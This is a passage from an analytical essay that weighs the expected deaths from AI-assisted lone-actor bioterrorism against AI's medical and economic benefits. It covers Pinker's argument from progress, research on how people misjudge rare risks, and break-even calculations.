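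The public record could also undercount attempts, because the police do not announce every plot they stop. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of attempts involving one toxin in the United States was more than 30 times the public count. If Righetti's estimate for epidemics were too low by the same factor, today's risk would be about 4.5 per cent a year instead of 0.15 per cent. At that rate, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of seeing no epidemic in 20 years, so the lack of such attacks so far can't rule out the higher figure. Righetti thinks security agencies, which may know more about failed plots, could narrow this range more than outside researchers could.

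## The argument from progress and the expected benefits of AI

Those estimates count the people whom AI might help to kill. Many more people may gain from it, and optimists such as Pinker think history shows how that balance usually turns out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human welfare has risen enormously over the past two centuries.
2. Technology was one of the main causes.
3. People kept predicting disaster along the way, and they were usually wrong.
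4. AI will continue the pattern.

If that is right, anyone who wants to restrict AI has to show why it is an exception. This is a weaker claim than that AI is safe, because good evidence of a particular danger would justify an exception.

### Two centuries of gains

The table combines United Nations and World Bank figures with historians' estimates for the early nineteenth century.

| | Early 1800s | 1990 | Recent |
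|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | about 43% | 9% | 3.7% (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years | 64 years | 73 years (2024) |
| People in extreme poverty | about 76% | 43% | 10% (2025) |

The early figures are rough, and the poverty row mixes two measures. The 1820 figure is the economic historian Michail Moatsos's estimate of how many people could not afford basic needs, while the later figures count people living on less than $3 a day. But no plausible correction would reverse the trends. With about 130 million births a year, a return to the child mortality rate of 1800 would mean roughly 50 million more child deaths annually.

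Progress can also reverse. Global life expectancy fell by more than a year and a half between 2019 and 2021 because of COVID-19, then recovered. In late 2025 the Gates Foundation projected that deaths of young children would rise that year for the first time this century. COVID-19 killed millions of people but is barely visible on a 200-year chart, so a rising average does not rule out the kind of event that worries Amodei.

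The second premise is also largely true. Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in 50 years and accounted for 40 per cent of the fall in infant mortality. The technology made these gains possible but did not guarantee them, because governments and charities had to pay for the vaccines and health workers had to deliver them.

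There is still a lot of healthy life to gain. Rees, who took the pessimistic side of the bet with Pinker, cites estimates that the world loses 1.65 billion years of potential life every year to premature death, and another 853 million healthy years to illness and disability. Together, that is nearly four months a year for every person. If AI reduced the loss by 1 per cent, people would gain about 25 million healthy years annually.

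### False alarms and what they cost

Pinker uses the Y2K bug as one of his main examples of a false alarm. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts feared they would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, yet many countries and small businesses that did nothing had no problems either. Predictions of mass starvation failed because farming improved and families became smaller. Resources did not run out as predicted because scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to use less, extract more or find substitutes.

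When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and millions of people notice and adjust. Probably nobody notices when a lone attacker gets closer to starting an epidemic, and there is no obvious equivalent of a price to warn them. Governments and companies would have to look for the danger deliberately, which they will do only if they already take it seriously.

Pinker also argues that false alarms do damage. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. In an example involving bioterrorism, he adds that the great powers refuse to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, partly because they want to keep them as a possible response to biological and cyber attacks. Exaggerating one danger can make another worse. This is a strong argument against threatening a nuclear response, but a much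 weaker one against filtering a chatbot, which does far less harm if the fear is mistaken.

Pinker also worries that, because attention is limited, a long list of unlikely disasters distracts people from climate change and nuclear war. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) replies that this begs the question, because whether AI deserves the resources depends on whether the risk is serious. Many mistaken predictions cannot settle whether it is. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a response to Pinker's 2018 book, objects that he offers no way to weigh the harm of worrying against the harm of a catastrophe.

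The third premise has a further weakness, which Pinker's own examples show. He lists the hole in the ozone layer and nuclear tests in the atmosphere among the problems that the world has dealt with. In both cases scientists raised the alarm and governments acted on it. Some predictions of disaster fail because they were foolish, some fail because people listened, and some come true, as the warnings about a pandemic did in 2020. Pinker accepts that not every warning is a false alarm, but then we can't tell from the record which kind the warning about AI is.

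He wrote rather little about biological weapons in particular in 2018. The essay mentions the teenagers in their bedrooms only in passing. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* quotes a fuller argument from the book, that breeding a sufficiently contagious and deadly germ would take "Nazi-like experiments on living humans", which even terrorists are unlikely to manage. This argument is somewhat persuasive about attackers who want to create a new germ worse than anything in nature, but less so about those who would settle for an existing one. The arguments he made for the bet with Rees, about motive and about complicated plots going wrong, better support his view of lone actors.

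### The quarrel with Alexander

Only parts of the open letters of autumn 2026 are relevant to lone attackers. The first of the four arguments in Pinker's September letter is that intelligence is not a quantity that can keep rising until it becomes omniscience. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

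Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that he sees no reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He notes that AI systems that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better forecasts, often without special training in those skills. He also notes that in 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not become generally smarter, and that in 2023 Pinker doubted they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the trophy sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

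Alexander clearly has the stronger argument in this exchange. The exchange also raises a problem for the third premise, because predictions that AI was about to stall have often been wrong too. Someone who discounts warnings of doom because earlier ones were wrong should, by the same reasoning, discount assurances about what AI will never be able to do.

But better models don't settle the dispute about lone actors, because Alexander's evidence concerns what AI can do on a computer, and the Active Site trial found no comparably clear gains in the laboratory. That result fits Pinker's point that knowledge requires experiments.

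Pinker's long reply in November begins with the extinction scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) finds that the two men disagree less than the length of their letters suggests. In Robbins's account, both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned outright, although Alexander would accept a permanent ban on superintelligence if research into controlling it failed.

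Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power AI gives to whoever uses it, including easier access to dangerous technologies. He says that people who find a rebellious AI implausible often dismiss this danger too. Pinker's strongest arguments are about AI that turns on its makers, so a reader could accept all of them and still worry that someone will use an obedient AI to start an epidemic.

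### Why past progress may be a poor guide

For nearly all of the two centuries in the table, only a state or an army could kill a million people. The record therefore can't show how well progress would survive if individuals could do it too. Pinker could reply that the world has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, survived Stalin and Mao, and cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent. This is evidence that people can manage a terrible technology. But only a few governments have ever had nuclear weapons, and they could deter one another by threatening retaliation, a threat that wouldn't stop a lone attacker who doesn't mind dying.

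Pinker also argues that technology protects people from dangers that were always there. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who observed that before people knew how to make fire, some must have died of cold while lying on the materials for making it. Similarly, people can now track asteroids that earlier generations would have seen only as they fell.

How much protection technology offers depends on the danger. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, part of a series that is sceptical about biological catastrophe, discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument from the fossil record, which suggests that nature poses less than a 0.1 per cent risk of human extinction per century. Technology can reduce such a small risk only slightly, so even a slight man-made risk of extinction could outweigh that benefit. Natural epidemics that kill millions are far more common, and technology can do a great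 deal to protect people from them. The same discussion notes that plagues which killed between a quarter and a half of the people in a region did not destroy European civilisation. That is reassuring about humanity's survival, but it does not make the deaths any less serious.

A subtler objection is that only survivors can look back on a record. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each face a 50 per cent chance of extinction per century, and another 1,000 each face a 1 per cent chance. After two centuries, about 250 of the first group and 980 of the second survive. All the survivors, including the 250 that were in great danger, have a past without a fatal disaster, so it seems they cannot infer from that past which group they belong to.

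This may go too far, because the safe group has about four times as many survivors, so survival itself may be evidence of safety. The philosopher Teruji Thomas defends a view of this kind in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), but how to reason about one's own survival remains controversial.

The dispute over survivorship bias hardly matters for lone attackers. Even a terrible epidemic would leave nearly everyone alive to record it, so historians would know if such attacks had been common. Survivorship bias is a serious objection only when optimists use the past to rule out extinction.

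### What AI has delivered so far

The fourth premise is that AI will bring gains like those of earlier technologies. Some of the best evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms.

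Earlier detection should save lives, but the trial has not yet shown that it does. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The saving in labour was clearer, as AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent in interim results, according to the medical news service ecancer.

In a second example, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians whose software checked their decisions with a language model made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. The researchers did not show that patients recovered more often as a result.

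Drug discovery has produced promising results at an earlier stage:

- Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung-disease drug and to design the molecule. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.
- Researchers at MIT had AI generate more than 36 million possible compounds and found two new antibiotics that worked against drug-resistant infections in mice.
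- FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, built a group of language-model agents that suggested an existing glaucoma drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. People then tested the idea in cells.

These are measured results, though most candidate drugs that do well in mice or small trials never reach patients. AI's demonstrated health benefits are still small compared with the 154 million lives saved by vaccines, as one would expect of a young technology. The case for very large benefits therefore depends on forecasts.

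### Forecasts of growth and cures

Economists' forecasts differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over or assist within ten years by the cost it would save:

1. AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, and using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 per cent of that, which gives 4.6 per cent.
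2. AI would reduce labour costs in these tasks by 27 per cent. Since labour is a little over half of the total cost, the overall saving is about 14.4 per cent.
3. 4.6 per cent × 14.4 per cent is about 0.66 per cent.

Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise output by roughly 1 per cent over a decade. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that it could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers whether AI could make growth about ten times as fast. It finds this plausible if AI can replace human labour in most jobs, but concludes that high confidence is unwarranted.

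After ten years, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year is about a third larger, while one growing by 30 per cent a year is nearly 14 times as large. The forecasts differ so much mainly because they assume different kinds of AI. Acemoglu based his estimate on experiments with tools from the early 2020s and left out new scientific discoveries, so it is a poor guide to the effects of systems that can do research. The forecast of explosive growth assumes systems that can do nearly everything people do, but a lack of energy, equipment or permission to build might still limit growth.

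Amodei's forecast for medicine is at the optimistic end. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress, and that the same few scientists often make several of them. This suggests to him that talent is scarce, and that a huge supply of it could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and perhaps to double the human lifespan.

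A rough calculation shows how ambitious this is. Rees reports that life expectancy rose by seven years over the past 25 years. At that pace, 50 to 100 years of progress would add 14 to 28 years, raising the world average from 73 to between 87 and 101. But much of the past gain came from reducing child mortality, which is already below 4 per cent, so further reductions would add far less. Most of the next 14 years would have to come from treating the diseases of old age, where progress has been slower.

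Pinker's argument about experiments also applies to this forecast. Cells take time to grow, and a trial of whether a treatment extends life must run long enough to measure survival. Amodei acknowledges these delays but thinks that better AI would find ways to shorten many of them. A sceptic who relies on the need for experiments to stop attackers should also expect it to slow the arrival of cures. The two cases differ somewhat, because a drug company has laboratories and staff that a lone actor lacks, but it also has to prove that its product is safe.

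Forecasts of benefit and of risk should also assume the same level of AI capability. It would be inconsistent to count a century of medical progress among the benefits while basing the risk estimate on a 2025 chatbot, or to pair highly capable attackers with Acemoglu's 1 per cent. Amodei is consistent, since he expects very large effects of both kinds. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes Amodei's call in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and is wary of how quickly nearly everyone agreed. Slowing down would postpone cures as well as dangers, and the delay in cures would mostly harm people who are ill now.

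### Whether the benefits need open access

The argument for alarm concerns wide access to AI, but many of the benefits come from specialists' use of it. Women in the Swedish trial benefited from AI without using it themselves, and almost no one who has benefited from vaccines could make one. If the largest medical benefits come from a few thousand laboratories and hospitals, society could get most of those benefits without giving every anonymous user a model that can troubleshoot virology. The historical record supports giving powerful tools to scientists, but it much less clearly supports giving them to everyone.

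Wide access has its own benefits. The Nairobi clinics needed a cheap, general model they could build into their own software, and people who cannot afford a doctor may get useful advice from a chatbot. Useful ideas also come from small companies and from universities in poor countries, which might struggle to get on a list of approved users. But the knowledge needed to treat malaria or high blood pressure overlaps only slightly with the knowledge needed to start an epidemic. The hard cases are in infectious disease research, where the overlap is large.

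That overlap also gives optimists their best reply on biological risk itself, because AI could help against natural pandemics. By Righetti's estimates, natural pandemics would remain more common than epidemics caused by lone actors, even with much better AI. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that the vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in that year. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) calculated that the vaccines would have prevented about 8 million more deaths if they had been ready within 100 days instead of after most of a year.

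To save millions of lives in the next pandemic, AI would have to shorten vaccine testing, manufacturing and distribution, detect the outbreak earlier, or help researchers prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. Faster vaccine design alone would not be enough. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and testing, manufacturing and distribution took up the rest of the time. All three improvements seem possible, and each would also help against a deliberate release.

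Vaccine developers and public health agencies could do most of this work with restricted models. Early detection is different because an outbreak can begin anywhere, and the first person to notice it may be a nurse in a small clinic without access to those models. A general model that recognises unusual patterns of symptoms would be most useful in such places, and it would not need information on how to build a virus.

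## Whether people overestimate or underestimate rare catastrophes

Pinker argues that false alarms are so common partly because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He says they play out scenarios in their heads, and two scenarios that are equally easy to picture can seem equally likely. Each new way of imagining disaster then raises their estimate of the chance that some disaster will happen. But psychologists have also documented the opposite mistake, in which people ignore a rare danger because they have never seen it happen. People could therefore fear lone attackers too much or too little, depending on which mistake they make.

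### Why fear may be too high

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described how people judge the frequency of something by how easily examples come to mind. This habit, the availability heuristic, often works because common things are usually easy to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Seeing a house burn down probably raises a person's estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire in the newspaper does.

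*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how often people die from 41 causes. Participants overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They also judged some causes to be more frequent than others that were equally common. The study's best-known conclusion is that people overestimate dramatic deaths, such as murders and tornadoes, and underestimate undramatic ones, such as diabetes. Pachur, who re-examined this conclusion, notes that the study also found dramatic deaths over-represented in newspapers. This suggests that the coverage misleads readers, but the correlation does not prove it. A man-made plague is both rare and dramatic, so these findings suggest that people would overestimate its likelihood.

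Fear also depends on more than the number of deaths. In *Rating the Risks*, another study from Paul Slovic's research group, three groups of lay people and one group of experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The students and the members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the experts considered it much less risky. The experts' ratings correlated strongly with the best estimates of annual deaths, but the lay ratings correlated only moderately.

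Much of the difference came from how many deaths people imagined in a bad year. Almost 40 per cent of lay respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the following year. Lay people also saw nuclear power as dreaded, unfamiliar, involuntary and beyond their control. Their ratings of dread and lethality, together with their own estimates of deaths, predicted their judgements of risk almost perfectly, whereas the experts' judgements were unrelated to dread.

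An epidemic started by a stranger with a chatbot has nearly every quality that made nuclear power frightening, so lay people would probably fear it more than its expected deaths justify. But the risk is also harder for experts to estimate. They had good death counts for cars and handguns, whereas lone actors have caused no epidemics, so experts have to build a model like Righetti's, in which most of the factors are guesses.

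Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing $20, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, which is roughly what a calculating person would pay. To avoid a painful electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10 for the same increase in probability.

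Sunstein then ran his own experiment, asking 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description and others a gruesome one.

| Average payment to eliminate the risk | One in a million | One in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | $71 | $194 | 173% |
| Gruesome description | $133 | $241 | 81% |

As Sunstein had predicted, the students responded less to the tenfold difference in risk when the description was gruesome, but not by a statistically significant amount. There was stronger evidence that they paid too little attention to the odds under both descriptions.

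The evidence that emotion makes this worse is not very strong. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat a finding from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, which found a small effect in the opposite direction. That attempt tested attractive prizes, not shocks, so it does not refute the result about fear, but it is a reason to repeat the shock experiment too.

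Conflicting risk estimates may add to the alarm. In a study by the economist Kip Viscusi, which Sunstein also describes, people received a high and a low estimate of a risk, one from industry and the other from the government. They gave more weight to the high estimate regardless of its source. Someone who reads Amodei and Pinker with equal respect may therefore end up closer to Amodei's view for reasons unrelated to their arguments.

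### What fear did after September 2001

Excessive fear of a rare catastrophe can cause deaths. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, examined whether Americans who avoided flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001 died on the roads instead. In the 12 months after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected from the monthly averages for 1996 to 2000, after allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes.

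Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, recount the dispute that followed. Su and colleagues objected in 2009 that driving had increased by 2.9 per cent in the last three months of 2001, almost exactly its usual yearly growth since 1970. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence had also risen, and they blamed stress. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with data from every state. Monthly driving had risen by 27.2 miles per person, compared with an average of 9.9 miles in the previous five years, and deaths had risen where people drove more, whether or not they lived near New York.

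The state data make it likely that some people died because they avoided flying. The estimate of 1,595 deaths is less certain, since it depends on a simple baseline and, as Gigerenzer acknowledges, such a study cannot rule out every other explanation.

The effect also varied between countries. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than expected and 10.6 per cent more bicycle journeys. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured.

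The harm fear does therefore depends on how people respond to it. If fear of a man-made virus made hospitals give up useful AI tools, some patients would suffer much as the American drivers did. But fear could save lives if it led governments to improve outbreak detection, even if no attacker appeared.

### Why quiet dangers get ignored

In most of these experiments, researchers told people the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn them from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning with 100 students in Israel. Half read descriptions of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money.

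In one problem, students chose between a 2.5 per cent chance of 32 points and a 25 per cent chance of 3 points. The rarer prize is worth slightly more on average (0.8 points against 0.75). Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose it, compared with 12 per cent of those who had learned about them by pressing buttons. Across six problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight.

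Part of the explanation is that small samples tend to under-represent rare events. The students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times per problem, and 78 per cent of them saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times when the event has a 10 per cent chance on each draw. The event should come up twice on average, but 392 people see it once or never, while only 323 see it more than twice.

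Other researchers have argued that people underweight rare events only because they have seen small samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond this sampling error. If small samples are the only problem, someone who knows how little 50 years without a catastrophe can prove will judge the risk from AI correctly. But if people also give rare events too little weight, that person might estimate the risk correctly and still not act on it.

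These gambles involved cents and probabilities of at least 2.5 per cent, which makes them very different from a one-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic. But people treat real disasters similarly. Sunstein reports that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then steadily declines as memories fade.

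Probability neglect can also produce complacency, because people tend to sort risks into safe and unsafe. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. An individual can sensibly ignore very small risks, but a government has to add them up. A one-in-500,000 risk would kill about 400 people in a population of 200 million. Righetti's main estimate of today's danger from lone actors, 2,000 expected deaths a year, is about one in four million for each person on Earth. Hardly anyone would change their behaviour over a risk of that size, yet 2,000 deaths a year would be worth some effort to prevent.

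*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that societies systematically neglect rare global catastrophes. People can learn to manage a shared fishery because they see the stocks shrink and can try again, but they get no practice with a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener blames the unavailability heuristic, meaning that people dismiss what they cannot recall, as well as mass numbing, in which concern fails to keep up with the number of victims, and weak deterrence of those who create the danger.

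The evidence for numbing is mixed, with published experiments ranging from medium-sized effects in the expected direction to small effects in the opposite direction. If numbing does occur, it matters a great deal here, because the largest epidemics account for most of the expected deaths. Someone who feels about the same about 100,000 deaths as about ten million will underrate those epidemics.

### Which mistake to expect

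The two bodies of research are compatible because they describe people in different situations.

| Situation | Expected reaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A vivid description of a disaster | Strong fear, with little regard for the odds | Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock |
| A long period without a disaster | Neglect | Going without flood insurance |
| The aftermath of a disaster | A surge of concern, which then fades | Buying earthquake insurance |
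| A tiny risk to each person | Treating the risk as zero | Not wearing a seat belt |

AI-enabled biological attack fits both of the first two rows. Amodei's essay and others like it describe the danger vividly, but nobody has experienced it. People who work on biosecurity read and write such descriptions all the time, so they are the most likely to overestimate the risk. Most other people, including most officials, have only the absence of attacks to go on, so they may underestimate it. COVID-19 has made epidemics easy to imagine, though not necessarily deliberate ones.

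Hertwig and colleagues describe a similar split over vaccines. A parent may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while a doctor has vaccinated many children and seen hardly any seizures. Both know the same statistics but may feel differently about the risk. Biologists who have worked beside peaceful colleagues for decades are in the doctor's position, and may find it hard to take seriously the idea that a biologist could be murderous.

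Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, but Slovic's group found the reverse for nuclear power. Surveys have found alarm among biorisk experts, which fits Wiener's view only loosely because the experts' estimates were high compared with those of superforecasters, who are not the general public.

### What an appeal to bias can prove

Pinker concedes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. On 2 October 2001, *The New York Times* described anxious Americans rushing to get Cipro, an antibiotic that most experts considered an unnecessary defence against anthrax. Sunstein quotes the article to illustrate fear after the September attacks. Two days after it appeared, officials announced the first case from the anthrax letters. Although the fear had a poor basis, an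 anthrax attack was already under way. The experts were still right that the pills were unnecessary, since the letters killed five people in a country of nearly 300 million.

Showing that a belief has a biased cause weakens it as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is serious, and then learns that experts are alarmed. If experts would be alarmed 90 per cent of the time when a danger is serious and 60 per cent of the time when it is not, their alarm raises the reader's estimate only to about 14 per cent. If they would be alarmed equally often either way, the estimate stays at 10 per cent. Even complete proof of bias therefore only returns the reader to their original estimate, and they need other evidence to judge whether that estimate was right.

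Bias can also spread through a whole community. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief about a risk can gain support as more people express it, because people learn from what others seem to believe and want their approval. A hundred people who repeat Amodei's warning may add nothing to the evidence he gave. Activists can start such a cascade deliberately, though Kuran and Sunstein note that such campaigns sometimes do good. The same pressures could keep a profession complacent if its members thought that worrying about bioterrorism looked foolish.

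*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* argues that Pinker gives no evidence that experts' estimates are inflated. The pages he cites discuss the heavy tail of terrorist attacks and mention neither of the biases he blames. The critique adds that he leaves out biases that would make people underestimate a catastrophe, such as overconfidence. These criticisms are fair, but the critique is less convincing when it suggests that knowing about the biases gives people who study these risks some protection, since a person can know about a bias and still have it.

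A claim that an estimate is biased is most useful when it includes the size of the bias. Righetti's main estimate was 14,000 expected deaths a year from lone actors if AI passed both of the study's tests. If fear had inflated that figure tenfold, the true figure would be 1,400, still enough to justify considerable precautions. It would take a thousandfold inflation to bring the true figure down to 14, which would hardly justify a separate policy.

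Untrained people's sense of a risk could be off by a factor of a thousand. In one study that Sunstein describes, people felt more outrage about nuclear waste than about natural radon gas, and this affected their sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk. But that study measured how threatened people felt, and forecasters have more reason to think about the odds because they must write down a probability and know that someone may check it.

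The forecasters who predicted the Active Site trial seem to have paid attention to probabilities. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine new trials with different results. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent as the imagined success rate of novices with AI rose from 5 to 50 per cent. People who neglect probability would have given much the same answer each time. The starting figure of 0.3 per cent could still be too high, because people tend to overestimate rare events and an estimate near zero can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

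A general tendency to exaggerate AI's dangers would explain why forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do, but not why they underestimated how quickly models' test scores would rise. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, barely above the 5 per cent who succeeded in 2025. They may have overcorrected, given how quickly models have improved on tests.

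Parry and colleagues' data also allow a rough check on how much the estimate falls when corrected for overestimating AI. They picked out the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, who had presumably overestimated AI less. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.18 per cent before they saw the results and 0.10 per cent afterwards, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 per cent for the whole group. The most accurate forecasters' estimates were about half as high, a reduction far smaller than a thousandfold one. With only 15 people, the exact ratio means little, and predicting a laboratory trial correctly does not show that they are right about how many people would want to start an epidemic.

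## Comparing expected lives lost and saved

Righetti's main estimate is that AI able to coach novices would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. AI would make up for the added deaths if it prevented about 0.02% of that yearly total.

12,000 / 62,000,000 ≈ 0.02%

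So if AI prevented one in 5,000 of the deaths that now happen each year, it would save as many lives as the extra attackers took.

The 12,000 figure comes from medians. The mean is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 deaths a year with AI, so 70,000 is a cautious figure to try next. The table also includes 305,000, the top of Righetti's 90 per cent range. Using it slightly exaggerates the loss, because it is the total with AI rather than the increase.

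| Extra deaths a year | Cut in other deaths needed to break even | Time in which as many people die already | Loss at $8.75 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.02% | under 2 hours | $105 billion |
| 70,000 | 0.1% | 10 hours | $610 billion |
| 305,000 | 0.5% | 43 hours | $2.7 trillion |

These are low thresholds for a technology that might transform medicine. Vaccines have saved about three million lives a year. AI would need to save about 1/250 as many to offset 12,000 deaths, and a tenth as many to offset 305,000. Medical trials so far have mostly measured outcomes such as detection and errors, not deaths, so the claim that AI will meet even the lowest threshold is still an inference, though a fairly safe one.

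Counting years of life instead of deaths makes the test somewhat harder, because much of medicine delays the deaths of old people, while an epidemic may kill the young. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the same were true of the victims, 12,000 deaths would mean the loss of 480,000 years of life. By the estimates Rees cites, the world loses 1.65 billion years of life to premature death each year, so AI would have to reduce that loss by 0.03 per cent to compensate. For 305,000 deaths, the required reduction is 0.7 per cent.

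The last column of the table uses the value of a statistical life. For a world population of about 8.2 billion, 12,000 deaths a year is an average risk of 1.5 in a million per person. At $8.75 million a life, removing that risk is worth about $13 per person a year. But $8.75 million is an American figure, and people with much lower incomes would pay much less for the same reduction in risk, so using it for everyone overstates what the world would pay. Using a lower value in poor countries would fix that, but it would also treat deaths there as less important.

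World output is more than $100 trillion a year. Acemoglu's forecast, a gain of roughly 1 per cent over a decade, would be worth over $1 trillion a year if it held for the whole world. That is more than the loss from 70,000 deaths, but less than half the loss from 305,000. Someone who expects little economic gain from AI and fears a very high death toll from lone attackers could reasonably conclude that the extra income would not justify the risk. They would also have to doubt the medical benefits to conclude that AI's benefits as a whole would not justify it.

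### What the sum leaves out

An epidemic also makes survivors ill, sometimes for years. In the figures Rees cites, the world loses about half as many healthy years to illness and disability as to premature death. If that ratio held for a man-made epidemic, including illness would raise the loss by about half.

If COVID-19 is a guide, economic damage probably matters much less than deaths. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that the pandemic killed 1.3 million Americans and reduced the country's output by nearly 4 per cent. At the paper's value of $10 million per life, the deaths amount to a loss of $13 trillion. Four per cent of American output is roughly $1 trillion a year, so even several years of such losses would add much less than the deaths themselves. COVID-19 is no guide, however, to the cost of a collapse in which frightened workers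 stopped delivering food or running power stations.

The sum also treats attacks as unrelated, but one successful attack might inspire others. If each epidemic led to an average of half another, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to two, so the expected deaths would double. If each epidemic led to an average of at least one more, the total would have no limit, and attacks would continue until somebody found a way to stop them.

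Finally, attackers might find a worse virus than the ones in the main estimate. In Righetti's scenario where AI also helps them find one, the median is 50,000 deaths a year and the top of the 90 per cent range is 984,000. To offset the higher figure, AI would have to cut other deaths by 1.6 per cent. An important medical technology could still achieve a cut of that size, though it is no longer trivial.

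Other omissions make the risk look too large. Righetti's estimate assumes no new safeguards and leaves out any help AI gives in stopping epidemics. But anyone using it to judge AI as a whole would have to add the expected deaths from attacks by states, accidents and every other way that AI might kill people. Even if AI as a whole were expected to save more lives than it took, that would not justify any particular release, which has to be judged on the additional deaths it is expected to cause and prevent.

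### Trading growth against catastrophe

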